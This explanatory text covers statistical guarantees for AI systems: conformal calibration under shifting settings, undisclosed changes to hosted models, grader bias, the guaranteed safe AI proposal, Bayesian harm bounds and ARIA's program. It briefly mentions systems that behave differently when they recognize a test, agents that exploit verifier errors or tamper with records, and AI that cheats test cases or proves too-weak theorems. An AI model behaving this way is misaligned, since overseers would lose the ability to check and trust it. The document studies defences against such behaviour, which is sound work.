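Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard general exam, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. It averaged 63.9% when the settings differed, and was 50.8% with the worst choice of calibration settings. Calibrating on a mixture of all twelve combinations of settings gave 68.6%. On a dataset of phone commands the average loss was only a few points, and some mismatches on other data raised coverage, so the size of the effect can't be predicted from the change in settings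 alone.

A safe remedy is to calibrate separately for every listed combination of settings and use the most lenient threshold. Coverage is then guaranteed for each of those combinations, but not for unlisted settings, and the prediction sets are larger.

### Hosted models that change without notice

Most users reach a language model through a company's servers and can't see its settings. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose. All nine developers offer dated or numbered versions of their models, but only five document a way to keep using a fixed version, and only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. No developer published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the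 one it evaluated.

A model can change without its provider disclosing it, and other researchers have looked for changes directly. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test to check whether answers from a server and a reference copy come from the same distribution. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) instead tracks the probabilities returned with a served model's words. On a benchmark of small deliberate changes, this method had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for comparing answers, and cost 14 cents a year to run instead of $146.

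When applied to real services, it found 37 suspected changes across 29 hosted models and seven providers. Thirty-four affected models whose weights are public, which users might have expected to stay the same. Two providers declined to give details when asked, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. Nobody outside the providers could confirm the changes.

Buying access through a reseller adds another doubt, about which model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested companies that resell access to well-known models. On math and science questions, the answers from one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed statistically from those of the official models. According to the paper, passing such a test doesn't certify a service, since the test covers only the prompts tried.

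*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make checks for model changes cheap enough for wide use while limiting both false alarms and missed changes. A customer who repeats a check every week also needs a sequential alarm, which accounts for the repeated testing. A real change may leave the error rate the same, and the customer can find out only by testing with fresh labels. Pan and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a system whenever its model, prompt or tools change, but a customer can't do this for an unannounced change.

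### Who decides that a claim is true

Conformal guarantees are relative to the labels used for calibration. The factuality filter ensures that, with probability 90%, whoever graded the calibration data would approve every claim that remains. Mohri and Hashimoto state that their theorem holds for any definition of support, whether the judge is an expert, a crowd worker or a program.

If the grader is sometimes too lenient, the true rate can be lower. Suppose each claim in a filtered answer has a 2% chance of being false and still approved by the grader. Up to 10% of answers with five claims then contain such a claim, so a 90% guarantee drops to 80%. If the grader errs only by being too strict, the guarantee still holds, but the filter deletes more than it needs to.

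Mohri and Hashimoto graded the claims themselves after finding extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. Grading by hand is slow, so newer studies use language models. Chen and colleagues had gpt-5-nano grade the claims and compared its judgments with human ones. Rehman and Yeh had each model family check its own claims, so a model may approve the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

On the same questions from Natural Questions, the passages supported 86% of Llama's unfiltered claims but only 76% of GPT-6 Luna's. Llama, a small older model, is unlikely to be that much more accurate. GPT-6 Luna may be the stricter grader, or may write more detail than the passages cover. Either way, the two percentages don't measure the same thing, so a 90% target doesn't mean the same for both models.

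A team can reduce the effect of automatic grading errors by having experts grade a random sample and using their grades to correct the automatic ones, as Zhang and colleagues did for their alarm.

### Why no filter can promise 90% for every question

All the guarantees in this section hold on average over questions. The theorem that rules out useful intervals at every input has a counterpart for text, which rests on the same argument as the limit on monitoring without labels.

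A question with a one-in-a-billion chance of being asked next almost certainly does not appear among 500 calibration questions. The calibration data would then look the same whether the claims in the model's answer were true or false, so the filter would behave the same way in both cases. If the claims were false, the guarantee would allow the filter to show one or more of them at most 10% of the time. The filter must therefore return a blank answer at least 90% of the time even when every claim is true. The same argument applies to every rare question, and most questions are rare.

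The argument fails if an assumption rules out the second world, such as one that the model errs about equally often on similar questions. Such an assumption may be reasonable, but the calibration data can't confirm it for the particular question being asked.

Without one, developers can still list topics or types of user and calibrate each separately, as with the rush-hour journeys. For a 95% target, each group needs at least 19 labeled questions before the filter can return anything but blank answers, and a hundred or more for stable results, so 20 topics would need about 2,000. The filter would remove most of the text on hard topics. Rehman and Yeh calibrated their three collections separately. At the 90% target, the filter kept 70% of the claims on TriviaQA but 36% on Natural Questions.

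Developers who can't list the groups can lower the overall miss rate instead. If a filter lets a false claim through in only 0.5% of all answers, it does so in at most 10% of answers for any group that makes up 5% of the questions, even if all the errors fall in that group. This takes a 99.5% target and at least 199 calibration questions. On Natural Questions, a 95% target left only 11% of the claims, so a 99.5% target would leave hardly any text.

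*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends risk control to losses that can rise as a system becomes more cautious, and derives guarantees on a prediction's average error within each group. The derivation starts with a bound on the group's average error multiplied by its share of all cases. Dividing by that share to bound the average error itself makes the guarantee twenty times looser for a group that makes up 5% of cases. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so predictions that are far too high for some members of a group and far too low for others can still satisfy the guarantee.

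## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI: bounds from a model of the world

The error targets for language models cover what a system writes, but an AI agent that trades electricity or runs a supply chain could do most of its harm through its actions. A calibration set can't include disasters that haven't happened yet. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose predicting the consequences of a system's actions with an explicit model and proving limits on those consequences, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI.

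Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A system that recognizes a test could also behave differently during it. Because a powerful AI will itself create new situations, they tell developers to assume that distribution shift will occur.

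### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts.

- The world model takes the state of the world and an action, and returns the possible next states with their probabilities.
- The safety specification describes acceptable outcomes. It gives a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a policy, which is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. The number could be the probability of a blackout within a year.
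- The verifier computes or bounds this number and issues a certificate that other people can check.

The system is safe enough to use if the number falls within a permitted range. The analysis of the taxiing aircraft used a small version of each part: a Markov chain, a rule against leaving the taxiway, and the model checker PRISM.

Every world model contains errors. Suppose that the model goes wrong at each step with probability at most ε, given that it was right until then, and that the verifier has proved that a policy meets its specification for n steps in the model. The policy then meets it in the real world with probability at least

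(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.

Under the proposal, a monitor would deal with change by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. If the two disagree, a simpler backup takes over. A self-driving car can't safely switch off in traffic, so its backup has to bring it to a safe stop. Outside the listed driving scenarios, the car would have to meet a smaller set of core safety rules. Like every monitor in the earlier sections, this one can miss a change that leaves its observations the same.

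The specification can also be wrong, because people may write down something other than what they want. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring a system to satisfy several specifications, or by assigning probabilities to different possible meanings of a word like "harm".

Errors in the verifier are the easiest to control. Finding a proof may take a lot of effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so people need to trust only the checker. Where no proof is available, the verifier may give an estimate that approaches the right answer with more computing time. This guarantee is weaker because the estimate may still be wrong when someone has to act on it.

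### Why one distribution may not be enough

Suppose an AI system managing a local power grid proposes to switch off a backup generator for one evening. The harm to avoid is a blackout. Engineers know the relevant probabilities only within ranges.

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that demand jumps | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Chance of a blackout if it jumps | 10% | 20% | 30% |
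| Chance of a blackout if it doesn't | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Overall chance of a blackout | 0.6% | 2.8% | 6.4% |

The last row gives the overall chance of a blackout, which is the chance under each condition multiplied by the chance of that condition, then added together. The highest figure is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 6.4%. If the grid operator accepts a risk of up to 5%, the plan passes under a model that uses the middle values, but a verifier that has to prove the limit for every distribution in the set rejects it.

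The middle values would be reasonable if the engineers had evidence that the possibilities balance out around them. This is Bayesian uncertainty, in which people can give each possibility a weight. But if a new tariff for charging cars starts that week and nobody knows how households will respond, the engineers have no basis for choosing weights. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. A set of distributions can represent it because the set doesn't assign weights to its members. The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI therefore allows the world model to return a set of distributions for each action, like the ambiguity sets for hospitals but at every step.

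Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this above all for people, whose behavior is too complex for a model that is both readable and accurate. The world model could list everything the households might do, and the verifier would check the plan against each item. But a list that is too broad makes the result useless. If every household might switch on everything at six o'clock, the worst case is a blackout, so the system can never turn the generator off.

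### The Bayesian bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, keep the weights on different theories of the world but don't average over the theories. They assume that one theory is correct. If most theories predict that an action is safe but the correct one predicts harm, a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Using the theory that gives the highest probability of harm is always safe, but it would block almost every action. Their method uses the theory that gives the highest probability of harm among those that are still plausible.

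Suppose four theories of how the grid works each started with a weight of 25%, and the data have since changed those weights by Bayes' rule.

| Theory | Weight now | Predicted chance of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.1% |
| B | 15% | 1% |
| C | 4.5% | 20% |
| D | 0.5% | 90% |

The weighted average is 1.6%, which would pass a 5% limit. The method instead goes down the list and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. With α = 1%, it keeps A, B and C. It drops theory D, which has 0.5% of the total. The bound is the highest prediction among the three remaining theories, 20%, so the system leaves the generator on.

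Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the starting weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds this bound for any action. In the example, α must be below 1.25% for δ = 5% and below 0.25% for δ = 1%. An α below 0.25% keeps theory D on the list, which raises the bound to 90%.

The proof resembles the one for sequential alarms. When the data come from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's weight does not rise on average, like a bettor's wealth in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never does, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its starting value, and that product is more than α. Because all the weights add up to 1, the true theory then always stays on the list, so the highest prediction on the list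 is at least as high as the true theory's.

The data don't have to be independent, because each theory gives probabilities to whole sequences of observations. The environment can also change, as long as one of the theories describes the change. For independent data, a simpler rule takes the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm, which is C in the example. This rule gives a valid bound once there are enough observations, but the theorem doesn't specify how many.

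The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list from the start, with a positive weight. To choose α, users also need to know roughly how large that weight is. A longer list is more likely to contain the true theory, but it makes each theory's starting weight smaller. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.005%, so the method must keep theories that the data have nearly ruled out.

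Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with that many theories. A player chooses among ten levers for up to 25 turns, and the game ends in an explosion if a payout exceeds a threshold. With a very small α, the method rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it allowed frequent explosions. Values in between did about as well as the plain weighted average. The limit on each action has to be strict, because a 10% risk on every turn gives a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 turns.

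For a real system, nobody could list all the theories. Before each action, the software would have to search for a plausible theory that predicts harm, and if it missed one, the bound would be too low without any warning. Bengio and colleagues say that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating the weights. They suggest training neural networks to do the search, but leave open how to stop the agent from learning to exploit the networks' mistakes.

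Another difficulty is that, as long as the records are accurate, a theory that counts only recorded harm fits the data as well as the correct theory does. If α is small enough, the method probably keeps both theories. The system can then avoid tampering with the records, provided the correct theory treats tampering as harmful.

### From an error in the model to a worse decision

An error in a world model matters only if it leads to a worse decision. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, bound the loss. Let J be the total reward a policy earns in the real world over H steps, and Ĵ the total that the model predicts. Suppose that each reward lies between 0 and R, that the model is off by at most ε_r on any reward, and that its predicted distribution of the next state is within a total variation distance of ε_p of the real one. Then

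| J − Ĵ | ≤ H ε_r + ½ H (H − 1) R ε_p

The formula comes from comparing runs that follow the policy in the real world for the first t steps and in the model for the rest. Increasing t by one moves a single step from the model to the real world. This lowers the expected reward by at most ε_r, plus the effect of landing in the wrong state, which has probability at most ε_p and can lose at most R on each of the remaining H − t − 1 steps. Adding these losses from t = 0 to t = H − 1 gives the formula.

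With exact rewards between 0 and 1 and ε_p = 1%, the predicted total reward for a 10-step plan can be off by 0.45 out of a possible 10. For 100 steps it can be off by 49.5 out of 100. This possible error grows roughly with the square of the plan's length, so a model that is accurate enough for short plans may be useless for long ones.

When an agent compares two plans, its predictions for both can be wrong. In the 10-step case, a plan has to look better than the alternative by more than 0.9 before the bound guarantees that it is better. A tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly equal plans. A model can also get a detail wrong every time, such as the color of the generator, and still rank every plan correctly. Zhu and colleagues therefore don't certify the model as a whole. The agent follows a change the model proposes only if the predicted gain exceeds a bound on the error for that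 comparison. Otherwise it keeps its usual behavior and someone checks the model further.

In small simulated worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, the rule cut the share of harmful decisions from 5.1% to 0.3% over 11,520 proposals. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on benchmarks where a language model must call software tools correctly.

| Share of tasks completed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
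| Language model alone | 63% | 74% |
| Always following the world model | 51% | 51% |
| Following it only when the gain exceeds the error bound | 92% | 92% |

Always trusting the world model was worse than not using one. The rule's error bounds come from conformal calibration on earlier requests, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to new surroundings.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that even an unlimited number of records of an agent's failures isn't always enough to tell whether the world model or the agent's way of deciding was at fault. The answer may depend on an action that nobody tried, in which case someone has to try it, ideally in a safe setting.

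### ARIA's program

The largest attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is the Safeguarded AI program of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. The program has £59 million in funding and began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

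In April 2025 ARIA funded nine teams to work on particular domains. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One uses PRISM to check AI that runs business processes. The other works on safety specifications and test problems for AI that coordinates millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Power companies have avoided such AI because it comes without guarantees. A third team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply chain and built mathematical models of how it works. These projects mostly produce specifications, models and benchmarks, which are needed before a certified system can be used.

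The plan changed as AI improved. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency canceled a competition to train specialized AI for the program because general models would soon have most of the same abilities. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, moves the £18 million for that work to software tools for modeling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. By December 2026, it was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The program ends in 2027.

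### AI systems that write proofs

Cybersecurity suits the method because software has an unusually exact world model. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does, while nothing comparable exists for a town's demand for electricity. In HACMS, a US military research program, verified software had already withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carries people. This software included the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system). But people had to write the proofs by hand, which took years.

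In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI agents had done this kind of work on the encryption code of the messaging app Signal in four weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents first wrote definitions of how the processor and operating system behave, then drafted the specifications with the researchers. About 1.2 million lines in the proof language Lean concern the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the compiled program matches the definitions. The agents marked 1% of the code for people to review.

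The proof covers only parts of the protocol. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that older versions with known security flaws failed the verification. This is a useful check on the specifications, because the old versions would have passed if the specifications were too weak to catch anything.

Results like this weaken the old objection that proofs take too much work. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. An AI system can't cheat a proof checker as easily as it can cheat a set of test cases, but it can still prove a theorem that is too weak to be useful.

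### Does a proof about the model say anything about the world?

Critics object that a proof applies only to the model, and that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. The Signal proof, for example, would not apply to a phone whose chip doesn't behave as defined.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This is right in principle, but someone has to choose ε or the width of the set, and too small a value produces a confident but false bound.

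They also argue that an AI system able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This inference is doubtful because a system that causes a disaster needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to account for everything the system might do. The system's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network in a form that nobody can audit.

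Their third reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This is the most convincing of the three, because a hospital that installed the sepsis model relied on assumptions about billing codes that few of its staff had seen. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and few people could review a world model with millions of lines.

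Harm is hard to specify even with a perfect model. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues define an action as harmful if its outcome is worse than some default level of well-being and another action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient at 0.7 on a well-being scale from 0 to 1, and another would have left the patient at 0.9. The choice of treatment did harm if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.6. People have to choose the default because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

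Developers could use a simpler measure in place of harm, but a capable system may satisfy the measure while doing damage it doesn't capture. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what people want. They add that AI systems can help by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict, and that some useful specifications are narrow, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesizer provably can't make certain pathogens.

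The size of the world is a separate obstacle. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for how many trials are enough to bound the error in every transition of a world with a finite number of states. For 16 states and 4 actions, bounding the error at 1% with 95% confidence takes about 98,000 trials of each state-action combination, or 6.3 million in all. The required number grows in proportion to the number of states, and a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. But the results of one set of trials can be reused for many decisions. In one of their tests, 664 trials covered 200 successive proposals, compared with 350,400 without reuse.

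Proofs about physical systems are also harder than proofs about code. Ammann concedes that it may not be possible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The program is instead looking at certificates that a neural network learns. One example is a function that acts like stored energy. If its value always falls as the system runs, the system must settle down. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check.

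Several parts of this dispute could be tested. ARIA's 2026 call for proposals included a track for teams that attack verified components. If the proofs are correct, every successful attack reveals a wrong assumption or specification, so the attacks measure how far the models differ from the world. Researchers could also test whether capable systems imply accurate models by asking an AI that plans well in some domain to write down its world model, then scoring that model's predictions in new situations.

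The bounds can be tested where the harm is fairly common. If the grid operator switched off the generator on 100 evenings and had 15 blackouts, a bound of 6.4% per evening would almost certainly be wrong. Trials could also show how many harmless actions the verifier blocks, and so whether the set of distributions is too wide to be useful. For a catastrophe with a claimed probability of one in a million per day, a comparable check would take about three million days, or 8,200 years, without a catastrophe. People would have to judge that bound by examining the model's assumptions.
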